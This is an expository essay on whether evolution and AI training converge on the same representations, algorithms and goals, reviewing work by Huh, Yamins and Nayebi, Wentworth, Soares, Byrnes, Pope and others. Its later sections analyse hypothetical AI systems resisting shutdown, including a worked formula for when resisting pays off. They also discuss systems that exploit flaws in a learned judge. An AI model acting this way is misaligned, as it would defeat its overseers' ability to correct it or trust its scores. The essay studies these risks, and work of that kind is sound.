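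Bosch and colleagues propose a different explanation for the agreement, the Umwelt hypothesis, under which each system represents what its own senses, tasks and resources require, and two systems agree to the extent that these overlap. Umwelt is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, but it can't see red. If the hypothesis is right, more brain capacity and more data would not give a bee human representations.

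The Umwelt hypothesis predicts that systems will differ systematically, in ways that suit each system's circumstances. If all good systems were instead approaching the same model of reality, their differences should look like random errors that shrink as the systems improve. Bosch and colleagues point out that mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor and people have three, and that many vision networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. The difference in receptors fits their hypothesis well, but the reliance on texture is harder to interpret because it could suit a network's training or be a flaw that better training would remove.

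Huh and colleagues already allow for part of this, since they expect models' representations to match only as far as the information available to the models does. The two hypotheses differ most about what happens as systems grow. On the Umwelt view, gradient descent should find the same representations as evolution where it solves the same problems, and a vision model trained on photographs solves many of the problems that human eyes do.

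A match between a network's representations and a brain's is also ambiguous, because both evolution and the animal's own experience shaped the brain. If training corresponds to learning within a lifetime, as Byrnes thinks, then the match may show that two kinds of learning produce similar representations. It would be little evidence about whether natural selection and gradient descent find the same solutions.

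### How independent are the networks?

Most of the networks in these studies are not fully independent cases, just as elephants and dolphins are not, since both inherited a neocortex from a common ancestor. The networks learned from overlapping collections of text and images on the internet. People usually photograph things that interest them, and their captions often sort the contents into familiar categories. Two networks could learn those categories from people without either having discovered them in the world.

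How much networks agree also depends on the data used to test them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a network's activity depends on both the network and the data it receives, so properties of the networks alone are unlikely to explain their agreement. If the test pictures fall into obvious groups, even quite different networks may separate them in the same way.

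Engineers' choices also make the networks alike. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like performance and choose designs that suit the available hardware. *An ontology of representations limits of universality* warns that researchers tend to notice and report the features that look familiar, so they may overestimate the similarity.

Even a small change to the training method can determine whether networks form similar representations. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of very simple networks, all with the same design, to compress data and then reconstruct it. With ordinary gradient descent, none of 48 pairs met the researchers' standards for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, however much data they used. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. Evolution differs from gradient descent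 much more than this, so we can't assume it would arrive at the same representation.

### Shared representations and goals

According to EPFL, the Platonic hypothesis raised hopes that advanced AI systems might become easier to compare, combine or align. Shared representations could well help with comparison. If two systems group situations in similar ways, researchers who find the concept of harm in one are more likely to find it in the other.

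But the usual measures don't show whether two systems have the same preferences. Suppose that two networks represent each possible outcome by two numbers, the number of people it affects and how strongly the network favours it. For three outcomes, the first network has (3, 2), (1, −1) and (4, 0). The second has (3, −2), (1, 1) and (4, 0), so its preferences are the opposite of the first's. The distance between any two outcomes is the same in both networks, because reversing the sign of every second number doesn't change how far apart the outcomes are. The networks' CKA and nearest-neighbour score are therefore both 1.

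Real systems could differ in the same way. A person who wants to protect a city and one who wants to attack it both need to know where its bridges and power stations are, and each needs to predict what the other will do. As both become more capable, their representations of the city should become more similar.

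## Whether hard tasks leave only a few possible solutions

Some researchers think that hard problems in general have few good solutions. For example, the attacker and the defender of a city come to represent it in similar ways because few other ways would work. If a problem has only one good solution, every search that solves it must find that solution, so evolution and gradient descent would reach the same one despite their differences.

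### The contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, used this idea to explain why networks trained to recognise objects resemble the visual systems of primates. They call one task harder than another if every system that solves the first also solves the second. A harder task adds constraints, so fewer systems can solve it. Cao and Yamins call this inverse relationship the contravariance principle. For example, far fewer networks can sort photographs into a thousand categories than can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, so any two that can sort the photographs are more likely to work alike.

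They admit that the principle is a tautology. But it establishes only that harder tasks have fewer solutions, and those solutions need not be more alike. For example, the numbers whose square is at most 100 range from −10 to 10. Requiring the square to be exactly 100 leaves only −10 and 10, which are as far apart as any two numbers in that range.

The principle is also in some tension with the attractor argument. Soares's argument requires general intelligence to be a broad target, whereas contravariance implies that hard tasks have small ones. Everyone who opens a combination lock finds the same combination, but that doesn't make it easy to find. Likewise, the principle predicts that successful searches will find similar solutions, but not how many searches will succeed.

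Cao and Yamins don't claim that any task has a unique solution. All species with a given ability may share one kind of brain circuit because no other kind works, or because only one of several workable kinds happened to evolve. They expect a network trained on the same task to resemble the animals' brains only in the first case.

### How matching layers lead to matching units

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned a version of the principle into theorems about layered networks, in which each unit sums weighted inputs from the layer before and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU.

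Two layers are weakly aligned if a single affine map, a fixed combination of scaling, adding and shifting, turns every pattern of activity in one layer into the corresponding pattern in the other. They are strongly aligned if each unit in one layer matches a single unit in the other, apart from a change of scale. Strong alignment looks much stricter, because an affine map can combine hundreds of units to reproduce one.

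Suppose two units in network A receive the totals x and y, while two units in network B receive x + y and x − y. These layers are weakly aligned, because we can calculate either pair of totals from the other. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. If we plot each unit's output as a height above the x-y plane, the surface is flat on one side of a straight crease and slopes on the other. A's creases run along the lines x = 0 and y = 0, while B's run along the two diagonals.

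Scaling and adding the outputs cannot move a crease, so an affine map can make the next layer of A match the next layer of B only if their creases coincide. This requires the units to match one to one. Weak alignment in two neighbouring layers therefore forces strong alignment in the earlier one.

This works only for units that the network uses. The task's inputs must fall on both sides of the crease, and the next layer must give the unit's output some weight. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m(ε), the smallest number of used units in the layer with which a network of that design can solve the task with an error of at most ε. If network A solves the task that well and its layer has d units, the fraction that match units in network B is

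AxisAlign ≥ m(ε)/d

If a task needs at least 600 units in a layer of 1,000, the theorem guarantees that at least 60 per cent of the layer's units will match. If the task needs only 50, the theorem guarantees only 5 per cent, although more may match.

### Zippering

The first theorem assumes that neighbouring layers are weakly aligned. Yamins and Nayebi's second theorem assumes weak alignment only in a final layer, and works backwards. If the units one layer back had different creases, the difference would show in the final layer, so the creases must match. The same argument then applies to the layer before that. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering.

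Adding a block of layers that cancel each other out and return their input unchanged would break the zip. Two networks could contain such blocks in different places and still produce the same output. Yamins and Nayebi prove that this can almost never happen in minimal networks (roughly, those without redundant units). The exceptions need weights so exact that a random choice would have zero probability of producing them. But training doesn't choose weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it favours the exceptions.

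They also prove a version for networks that match only approximately. Let e be the mismatch in the final layer, and suppose that a mismatch can grow by a factor of up to L with each step backwards. If e is small enough, the fraction of units k layers back that match with an accuracy of at least θ is at least

1 − e²L²ᵏ / ((1 − θ)²d)

With 1,000 units per layer, e = 0.1, L = 2 and θ = 0.9, the formula guarantees that about 94 per cent of units match three layers back and 74 per cent match four layers back, but it guarantees nothing five layers back. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated L for real networks, so nobody yet knows how far the guarantee extends in practice.

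### Do real networks and brains meet the conditions?

The theorems apply however the networks were produced, so in principle they cover a network that evolved. But zippering requires the two final layers to agree on every input, which is a stronger condition than both networks being right. Two networks can give the same answers with different confidence, and the language models trained with evolution strategies solved different problems from those trained with reinforcement learning, despite similar scores. Many questions, such as how to run a company, also have more than one good answer.

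The networks don't need the same depth or width, as long as their layers can be paired up. Yamins and Nayebi extend the theorems to transformers, the design behind most language models. They find that strong alignment should occur inside each block, but not in the running total that carries information between blocks. They expect the ideas to carry over to networks with feedback loops, which are abundant in brains, but their main theorems don't cover these networks.

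It is harder to judge whether networks and brains are minimal. Yamins and Nayebi think large networks probably use a good share of the units in each layer, because the layers are narrow compared with the breadth of the tasks and larger language models keep making better predictions. They suggest testing this by removing units, but report no measurements. They also speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because these save energy. But brains may not be minimal, since biologists know of neural circuits with different structures that do the same job, and many regard this variety as a source of robustness.

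The general principle has some experimental support that doesn't depend on these conditions. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study by Huang and others, which found that harder tasks made the activity of separately trained recurrent networks more alike but their weights less alike. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks that learned to produce several brain-like rhythms and developed different internal structures depending on how training began. In most runs, the units that produced the theta rhythm stayed fairly independent of the rest. The beta and gamma rhythms could fall anywhere within broader frequency bands, so the networks had more than one way to produce them.

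### What a capable agent has to know

We can also ask what any successful system must contain. In 2021, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, set out a research programme to answer this with "selection theorems". Such a theorem would apply to both evolution and gradient descent, because it depends on which abilities a process selects for, not on how the process works.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved several results by treating tasks as bets. After making some observations, an agent must bet on whether an event will follow a certain series of actions. Its regret is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible. Suppose the event has a probability of 80 per cent, and the agent bets against it 4 per cent of the time. It then wins with probability 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.776, so its regret is 1 − 0.776/0.8, or 3 per cent.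 An agent with low regret therefore rarely makes the wrong bet when one outcome is clearly more likely.

Suppose that food lies to the left if a bell rang earlier, and to the right if it didn't. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way in both, and will do badly in at least one, so it has to remember the bell to achieve low regret. Nayebi proves that any agent with low average regret must remember such distinctions. If two agents' regret on the same bets approaches zero, and neither remembers anything the bets don't require, their memories correspond one to one.

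That correspondence could be any relabelling, however complicated, but for the networks covered by Yamins and Nayebi's theorems, the map between the two is affine. Nayebi's result also excludes an agent that remembers the colour of the walls when no bet depends on it, and people remember many such details. The theorems treat each bet as a goal given to the agent, so they don't restrict which goals it would pursue on its own.

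Wentworth has also proposed that some concepts are useful to many different minds because of how the world is structured. In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), he writes that distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a few summary quantities, because noise wipes out the other details. Temperature would be a widely useful concept, for example, because a room's temperature might matter to someone next door, while the exact positions of its air molecules make no difference. This idea, known as natural abstraction, could explain why evolution and gradient descent might arrive at the same concepts even when they select for different tasks, but it remains a conjecture.

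Mathematicians have proved related results about simple machines with hidden states. Earlier work showed that, within certain classes of these machines, all those with the same behaviour reduce to one smallest form. For example, a machine that outputs 0 and 1 alternately on the command "continue" and pauses on the command "stay" needs only two states. A machine with four states can behave identically, but merging its states in pairs gives the two-state machine.

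Two networks trained on different data never behave identically, so Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studied machines that behave only similarly. Cifuentes proved that, under certain conditions, such machines also have similar smallest forms if they belong to one of two classes, called linear and predictive. Without such restrictions, machines with the same behaviour need not share even an approximate smallest form. Applying the result to AI therefore requires assuming that networks contain linear or predictive machines. Experiments have found some evidence of predictive ones, but nobody has yet looked for linear ones.

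### The clock and the pizza

To find out whether networks share an algorithm, researchers have studied how some very small ones work. They often use modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 makes 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers that wrap round at 59.

Neel Nanda and others had earlier found a network using what Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. It places each number at an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and reads off the number at the resulting angle. Adding the angles requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points. The network can do this with attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different inputs.

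Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks often use another method, the pizza algorithm. It also places the numbers on a circle, but then finds the midpoint between them. On a twelve-hour dial, the pairs 11 and 1, 10 and 2, and 8 and 4 each add up to 12, and their midpoints all lie on the vertical line through the centre. Every other total has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. This requires absolute values, which ReLU units can compute easily, instead of multiplication.

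The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock lacks. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't show that the totals are 8 and 10. For numbers a and b, the two algorithms give each possible answer c a score:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor in the pizza formula falls to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

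They then varied the strength of attention from none to full. Weak attention led to the pizza and strong attention to the clock. The change between them was sharp and came later in wider networks. Many networks used neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. All the networks had the same task, so the task alone did not determine how they represented it.

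### One algorithm or several?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one method. This method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 (7 × 13) that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 59 doesn't split into factors like this, but the networks do something similar. Each circle narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on it, and only the right answer belongs to every group.

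McCracken and colleagues prove, for idealised units, that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number at which the sums wrap round. By their formula, five random circles are enough when sums wrap round at 59, and eleven when they wrap round at 59,000, for a 90 per cent chance that the right answer beats every wrong one by at least a tenth of its score.

The clock and the pizza have been compared to two programs that carry out the same procedure with different data structures. The comparison is reasonable, but any two methods look the same if we describe them abstractly enough. Whether these networks converged on the same solution therefore depends on how much detail we include in the description.

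In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further, arguing that the clock doesn't occur in practice. They re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, studying whole groups of units together. In the supposed clock network, the first layer's activity formed a flat disc, as in the pizza network, which is the shape midpoints produce. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were nearly indistinguishable on this measure.

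A different design, which receives the two numbers side by side, produced a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. Flattening a torus in the right way gives the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place all these networks in one family. But flattening loses information. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have separate points on the torus but share a point on the disc. Networks from the same family could therefore fail on different problems.

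Most of these comparisons varied the network's design. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) kept the design, data and starting weights the same and changed the learning rule. Some rules led networks only to memorise the training examples. Every rule that led to generalisation produced the same circle-based algorithm, but the number of neurons that carried it varied. With a standard form of gradient descent, the network effectively used about 154 of the 256 neurons in its first layer. When every neuron received a learning signal of equal strength, it used about 254. In a first layer of 2,048 neurons, the figures were 332 and 2,046.

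The problem seems to have determined the algorithm here, while the learning rule determined how the network implemented it. Networks that spread the computation over more neurons were less impaired when the researchers deleted some, while those that used fewer learned subtraction about twice as fast. The results also make minimality look doubtful as a general assumption, since the number of neurons a network used depended heavily on how it was trained. None of the learning rules worked by mutation and selection, so the experiment doesn't show that evolution would find the same algorithm.

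Defenders of contravariance can reply that modular addition is easy, so they would expect it to have several solutions. Cao and Yamins warn against studying simplified tasks for this reason. The reply is fair, but it leaves the principle hard to test, because researchers can fully work out a network's algorithm only on simple tasks, where the principle predicts the least agreement.

### Is general-purpose search a forced solution?

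If general intelligence requires a particular algorithm, the leading candidate is general-purpose search. Wentworth defines this as a process that takes a problem or goal from a wide range and returns a plan that achieves it. The goal might be to find housing for thirteen people at two days' notice or to moderate an online debate.

Wentworth points out that people mostly search by narrowing down the options first. Listing complete plans and scoring each one, which is what people often imagine when they hear "search", would be hopelessly slow. Someone planning a trip to the grocery shop may start by looking only at their calendar, because free time is scarce and shops are plentiful. Once they have found a free hour, they choose a shop near where they will be, then check that they can get the frozen food home. Ignoring most of a problem's constraints at first is a general way to produce useful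 rules of thumb for many different goals.

Wentworth gives two main reasons to expect training to produce such a process. One procedure that handles many problems takes less space than a separate procedure for each, and he thinks training favours compact solutions because they leave more weights free to vary. Search can also solve the smaller problems that make up a larger one. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, you can plan one from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from there to Seattle. A system that can give its search a new destination can use the same machinery for each stage. Thane Ruthenis added in reply that a system can't rely on memorised responses in situations it has never met.

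A few days earlier, Ivan Vendrov had argued in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* that gradient descent favors rules of thumb that take less computation than search. He cited AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, which plays at a very high level and probably doesn't compare many possible moves before choosing one. He made an exception for problems with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, where a network might have to search.

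Vendrov and Wentworth were partly using the word "search" differently. Vendrov meant a process that evaluates many candidates before choosing the best, so he regards ordinary human problem-solving, which may consider only a few dozen, as "not very search-like". Wentworth counts human problem-solving as a central example of search. Vendrov could therefore be right that networks won't examine thousands of plans, even if they learn to solve problems as people do.

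Vendrov wrote that Wentworth's essay had moved him substantially towards expecting networks to learn search, even though search takes a lot of computation. The essay's discussion of general ways to produce rules of thumb persuaded him most. He still rejected the argument from compactness. He reasoned that if training favoured short descriptions, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of ten or more, but they had managed only a factor of about two before performance collapsed. Another reader replied that a solution could have half of its directions free to vary, which is a lot, and the model might still not shrink tenfold.

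Vendrov accepted the argument from sub-problems only for networks that can feed their results back into themselves, which the transformers of 2022 did not do within a single pass. Current language models can write down results and read them back, so they could reuse one procedure on a series of sub-problems. This removes an obstacle to general-purpose search, but it doesn't show that the models have learned it, and neither essay reports an experiment.

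If Wentworth is right, evolution and gradient descent could converge on the same algorithm as well as the same capability. But this algorithm is so useful because it accepts almost any goal, which means two systems could use exactly the same algorithm to pursue opposite goals.

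## What each position predicts about learned goals

If two systems can use the same search algorithm to pursue opposite goals, something other than the algorithm must determine the goals. A thought experiment helps to separate the competing views about what does. In it, engineers train a capable system many times, changing one thing at a time, such as the random seed (which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples), the data, or the reward (the rule that scores the system's behaviour). They then put each trained system in situations that training never covered and observe what it steers towards. Few writers frame their views this way, but their arguments imply predictions about the results.

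### Sugar, sex and contraception

Natural selection favoured genes that made more copies of themselves, counting copies carried by relatives, and biologists call success at this inclusive genetic fitness. Soares points out that our ape ancestors couldn't reason about genes, so they ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. People eventually learned about genes, but they kept eating and having sex for the same reasons, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without passing on their genes.

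Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes hypothetical creatures that did want fitness. They would eat only because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, and they wouldn't bother with sex that involved birth control. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes adds that people like this would bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm.

A toy model shows how such a mismatch can arise. Suppose an animal values each food at

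a × sweetness + b × calories

and that in every food its ancestors ate, the two numbers were equal. Any animal with a + b = 1 then values every food correctly, whether it cares only about calories, only about sweetness, or about both. Selection fixes the sum of a and b but not how it divides between them. An artificial sweetener with a sweetness of 1 and no calories is worth a, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The animals now behave differently, although they all had the same score before.

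The model also illustrates why Yudkowsky expects the world to correct false beliefs but not unintended goals. Someone who thinks a diet drink contains 150 calories can find out otherwise by reading the label, but this doesn't change how much they like sweetness. Similarly, Soares thinks cleverer people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of good meals with calculations about fitness.

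The contrast between beliefs and goals is real but less sharp than it sounds. False beliefs can last for centuries if acting on them does no harm, as astrology shows. Some bad goals do get corrected, since an animal that enjoyed eating poison would leave few descendants, and engineers can retrain a system that behaves badly. The argument applies only to goals whose faults either don't lower the score or appear only after training has stopped.

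### Whether capabilities generalise further than alignment

Soares concludes that capabilities generalise further than alignment, meaning that once a system can act far beyond the situations it was trained on, it will stay skilled but stop behaving well. Byrnes explains the reasoning by comparing science with ethics. The same scientific method worked for seventeenth-century physics and twenty-first-century biotechnology because experiments show which ideas are wrong, but no experiment shows that a goal is wrong.

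Soares imagines a developer that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems follow instructions in English, let operators remove them from games, and answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. The developer concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes far more capable and starts to resist being shut down, because it can now see how a shutdown would interfere with its plans.

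If this is right, goals should vary with details of training that don't affect the score. Two runs with different seeds might pass all the same tests but pursue different goals. The argument doesn't require them to differ, though. If a liking for sweetness is easier to build than a concern for calories, every run may acquire the same unintended goal. People all over the world like sweetness, for example, even in drinks without calories. If runs with different seeds learned the same goal, that would therefore be evidence that goals don't vary between runs, but not that the goal is the intended one.

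The claim is hard to test early. Soares doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against it. He says chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but this doesn't make an enhanced chimpanzee more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger for the sake of fitness. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing systems pass certain levels of capability without trouble, though he can't specify the levels. He concedes that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late.

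In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argues for the opposite conclusion. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers people would prefer. The reward model is often a small addition to a much larger network, which suggests to Millidge that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Similarly, checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Someone judging an outcome can also play safe when unsure by assuming it is bad, but someone trying to achieve a particular outcome has no such simple rule. Byrnes gives the example of a super-plague, which he opposes even though he doesn't know how to make one.

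Much of the disagreement between Millidge and Soares arises because they address different questions. Millidge's evidence is mostly about whether a system can recognise what people value. That is a question of fact, so Soares would also expect a capable system to get it right. He worries that the system may not act on what it recognises. Millidge expects developers to connect recognition to action by training or planning against a learned model that evaluates outcomes, but he admits he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in every part of such a system. He also warns that a system might find flaws in that model if it optimises directly against it.

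A judge's rare mistakes can matter a great deal when a system searches for high-scoring answers. Suppose the judge mistakenly scores one answer in 10,000 above every good answer. A system that submits one answer at random will submit such an answer 0.01 per cent of the time. With the same judge, a system that generates 100,000 answers and submits the highest-scoring one will do so with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995 per cent.

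Byrnes thinks the answer depends on how independently a system works. If people take part in every step, they can say what they think of each new option as it appears. A system that generates ideas, judges them and builds on the good ones by itself will keep creating options that nobody considered when choosing its goals. In January 2025, he wrote that no public model could do this to any significant degree. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, and that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, comes closer. But a computer can check a proof, as Byrnes had noted about earlier theorem-proving systems such as AlphaProof. He is most concerned about fields where a computer can't check the results, such as law and business strategy.

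### Was fitness ever the target?

Some critics think the contraception argument misdescribes what evolution did. Kaj Sotala holds that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and was never a target. In Byrnes's summary of this view, evolution made people like sweet food and sex, and they still do.

Peppered moths show the appeal of this position. When soot blackened trees in industrial England, birds spotted pale moths more easily, and dark moths became common. Pale moths recovered once the air was cleaner. Saying that selection favoured dark wings and then pale ones is more informative than saying that it favoured fitness throughout.

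Zack Davis makes a similar point in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir. Simplicia says that everyone describes a farmer as breeding cows for milk, though we could also say the farmer breeds them for fitness, since the chosen cows have the most calves. If we describe natural selection the way we describe the farmer, it shaped people to find mates, hunt, gather, make allies and avoid disease. People still want many of these things, so human evolution looks much more like a case of training for something and getting it.

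Defenders of the contraception argument reply that reinforcement learning works the same way. Suppose a Go program learns by playing against copies of itself. A crude trap wins games early, so training reinforces it. Once the copies learn to avoid the trap, training stops reinforcing it, just as selection stopped favouring dark moths. If changing pressures mean that fitness was never a target, they also mean that winning isn't a target for the Go program.

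Sotala's side can answer that the rules of Go keep rewarding the same result, while natural selection can reverse what it favours. Selection may favour bacteria that make a toxin when few others can resist it, but once nearly all can, it favours those that save energy by not making it. This difference is real but only one of degree, because a bacterium that made the toxin only when it was useful might do well throughout.

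The new description also doesn't solve the engineer's problem. It predicts that a system consistently rewarded for caring about people will care about people. But in the toy model, we can equally say that selection favoured a liking for sweetness, a liking for calories, or any mixture of the two, and these descriptions give different predictions about the sweetener. Doomimir gives two examples from breeding. Researchers who selected insects for small populations got insects that ate one another's larvae, and breeders who chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop got bullies that made their neighbours lay less. Simplicia replies that such results surprise only people who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting. That may be true, but it means engineers have to identify the right description beforehand.

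Jacob Cannell defends evolution's record more directly in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). Humans are more than ten thousand times as numerous as one would expect of a typical great ape species. Cannell argues that if intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, we might have found the ruins of dinosaur or elephant civilisations that died out this way. He adds that contraception is thousands of years old, and that many people consciously want descendants.

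Critics object that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations as such. Suppose carriers of a gene always have 5 per cent more offspring than other members of their species, but everyone has 10 per cent fewer once all of them carry it. The gene spreads, and each animal ends up with 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times as many offspring as before. By the critics' measure, people who could raise more children but choose not to are failing, however many people there are. Cannell replies that humans count as a success on any reasonable measure, and that only a near-total failure would resemble the disaster that pessimists expect from AI.

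Both sides can be right, because most people spread across the world without wanting to maximise their fitness. Cannell's evidence shows that a mismatch between goals and selection can last a long time without disaster. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when people or machines have far more options, and as Cannell acknowledges, if our own ancestors had failed, we would not be here to observe it.

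### New training runs or a new environment?

Pope accepts that human goals have little to do with genetic fitness, but denies that a trained system changed its behaviour when its environment changed. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he says that people learn throughout their lives from pleasure, pain and surprise. In his view, a modern person never had an ancient forager's goals, so those goals could not have gone wrong when the environment changed. He therefore treats the forager and the modern person as separate training runs.

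Pope expects a language model's goals to come mainly from its data. For example, replacing the Adam optimiser with LION should make very little difference to how nice the model is. If so, changing the random seed should matter little too. Pope's basic rule is that training a model to do something in one situation makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations.

He also proposes testing whether advances in capability make alignment methods less effective. He lists eight methods and eleven advances, and suggests picking from the 88 possible pairs at random. He expects some problems that ordinary engineering can fix, except with methods that depend on a network's internal structure. He is more worried about models that repeatedly generate their own training data, because small changes could build up over many rounds.

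Pope is right that a modern person's brain learns in the modern environment, not the ancient one. But there is still a mismatch between that environment and the one in which our genes spread. The genes that build our sense of taste spread before ice cream existed, and that sense of taste now trains each new brain in an environment full of it. A developer who reused an old reward in a new setting could have the same problem.

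Rejecting the analogy doesn't make goals predictable either. To apply Pope's rule, we need to know which situations a system will treat as similar. A sweetener tastes like sugar but differs from it in calories, so we can't use the rule alone to predict what the animal in the toy model will do. We also need a theory of how networks generalise, such as one based on a bias towards simple functions.

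Simplicia argues that natural selection gave very sparse feedback, because it affected only how many copies of a gene survived. Engineers can give a network the right answer for billions of examples, which leaves much less room for unexpected goals. In the toy model, a single sweetener labelled as worthless would force the parameter *a* to be zero. But the label removes only this ambiguity, and an engineer has to think of adding it. If calories had also always come with a bright colour, the animal might still prefer brightly coloured food.

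Doomimir doubts that training can ever be precise enough. If a good future depended on getting 100 yes-or-no choices in a system's goals exactly right, only about one combination in 10³⁰ would work. Simplicia suspects that a close approximation would keep much of the value. The experiment with seeds and data can't settle this, because they disagree about how bad it would be to get the goals slightly wrong.

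### Asking what the reward is

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he draws a less comforting conclusion. He asks what a system's reward function and learning algorithm are, and illustrates why with a story about a minor goddess, Ev. She designs people 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives, such as a dislike of pain and a liking for sweet food when hungry. She adjusts the design until people in Africa do well, then leaves and comes back in 2025.

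Some people care intensely about tattoos and the position of Jupiter. Some take drugs to suppress the hunger they evolved to feel. Many spend their evenings exploring imaginary landscapes on a screen, out of a love of novelty that evolved because it led people to explore their surroundings. Byrnes sees a pattern in which cultures, as their technology improves, tend to find things that satisfy innate drives more directly than anything in the original environment did.

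We don't know exactly what Ev wanted, so we can't say whether her project failed. If people replaced their DNA with a more durable molecule, she might be delighted or horrified. We can't say whether natural selection failed either, because natural selection has no goals. Whether or not her project failed, Ev knew every detail of her design and still didn't foresee what people would come to want, and Byrnes thinks AI developers could be surprised in the same way.

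On this view, changing the reward should change a system's basic likes and dislikes, while changing its experience should change what they attach to. Changing the random seed might leave those likes and dislikes the same but lead to different interests. But the reward is not itself the goal. Byrnes notes that he doesn't want to take cocaine, although it would strongly activate his brain's reward system, so someone who knew only how that system works could not infer his goals.

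Others think human goals were easier to foresee. In a January 2026 comment on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Falk Lieder disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that ice cream, the sweetener sucralose and sex with contraception would have been very hard to predict. Lieder says that in each case, evolution had built a mechanism to detect that an animal had reached a useful subgoal. Simplicia similarly thinks that aliens watching early humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun.

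These predictions are easy to make now that we know the answer. Someone who knew about the sweetness detector could probably have predicted that people would like very sweet food, but not that they would like open-world video games. The forecaster also has to know the detector in detail. In *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, Hanson gives the example of two kinds of human, one that recognises water by its smell and another by how it feels. Only the first might drink something that smelled like water but didn't feel like it. Both designs would have worked equally well while only water fitted either description. A fairer test would be to give forecasters a new system's reward, learning algorithm and data, and have them write down which goals it will learn before anyone observes it.

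### Do goals have attractors too?

Soares himself expects systems with different final goals to converge on intermediate aims such as survival. Philosophers and AI researchers call this instrumental convergence.

Suppose that a system will achieve its goal with probability p if it keeps running and q if people shut it down. If it resists, it avoids the shutdown with probability r, but resisting lowers its chance of achieving the goal by c, perhaps because the attempt does damage. Resisting helps if

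r(p − q) > c

With p = 0.6, q = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the left side is 0.25, so the system has reason to resist unless c, the downside of resisting, is greater than 0.25. The calculation is the same whether the goal is to cure a disease or to make paperclips. But a system whose only goal is to finish its current sentence gains almost nothing from running longer, so p and q are nearly equal. If a system's goal includes leaving people in control, resisting would defeat that goal, so c is large.

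Instrumental convergence depends on a system's circumstances and on its having a goal that takes time to achieve. If a system avoids being shut down, we can infer that it has some reason to keep running, but we learn little about its final goal, because many different goals would give it such a reason.

According to *The Selfish Machine*, aliens that evolved by natural selection would plausibly share some of our vices, such as selfishness and a hunger for power, because selection is so competitive and favours altruism only under particular conditions. If so, evolution tends to produce similar goals in separate lineages, because organisms compete to reproduce. Ordinary training, by contrast, lowers a network's error whether or not the network has any interest in surviving. However, developers keep and copy the models that customers prefer, which adds a weak form of competition between models.

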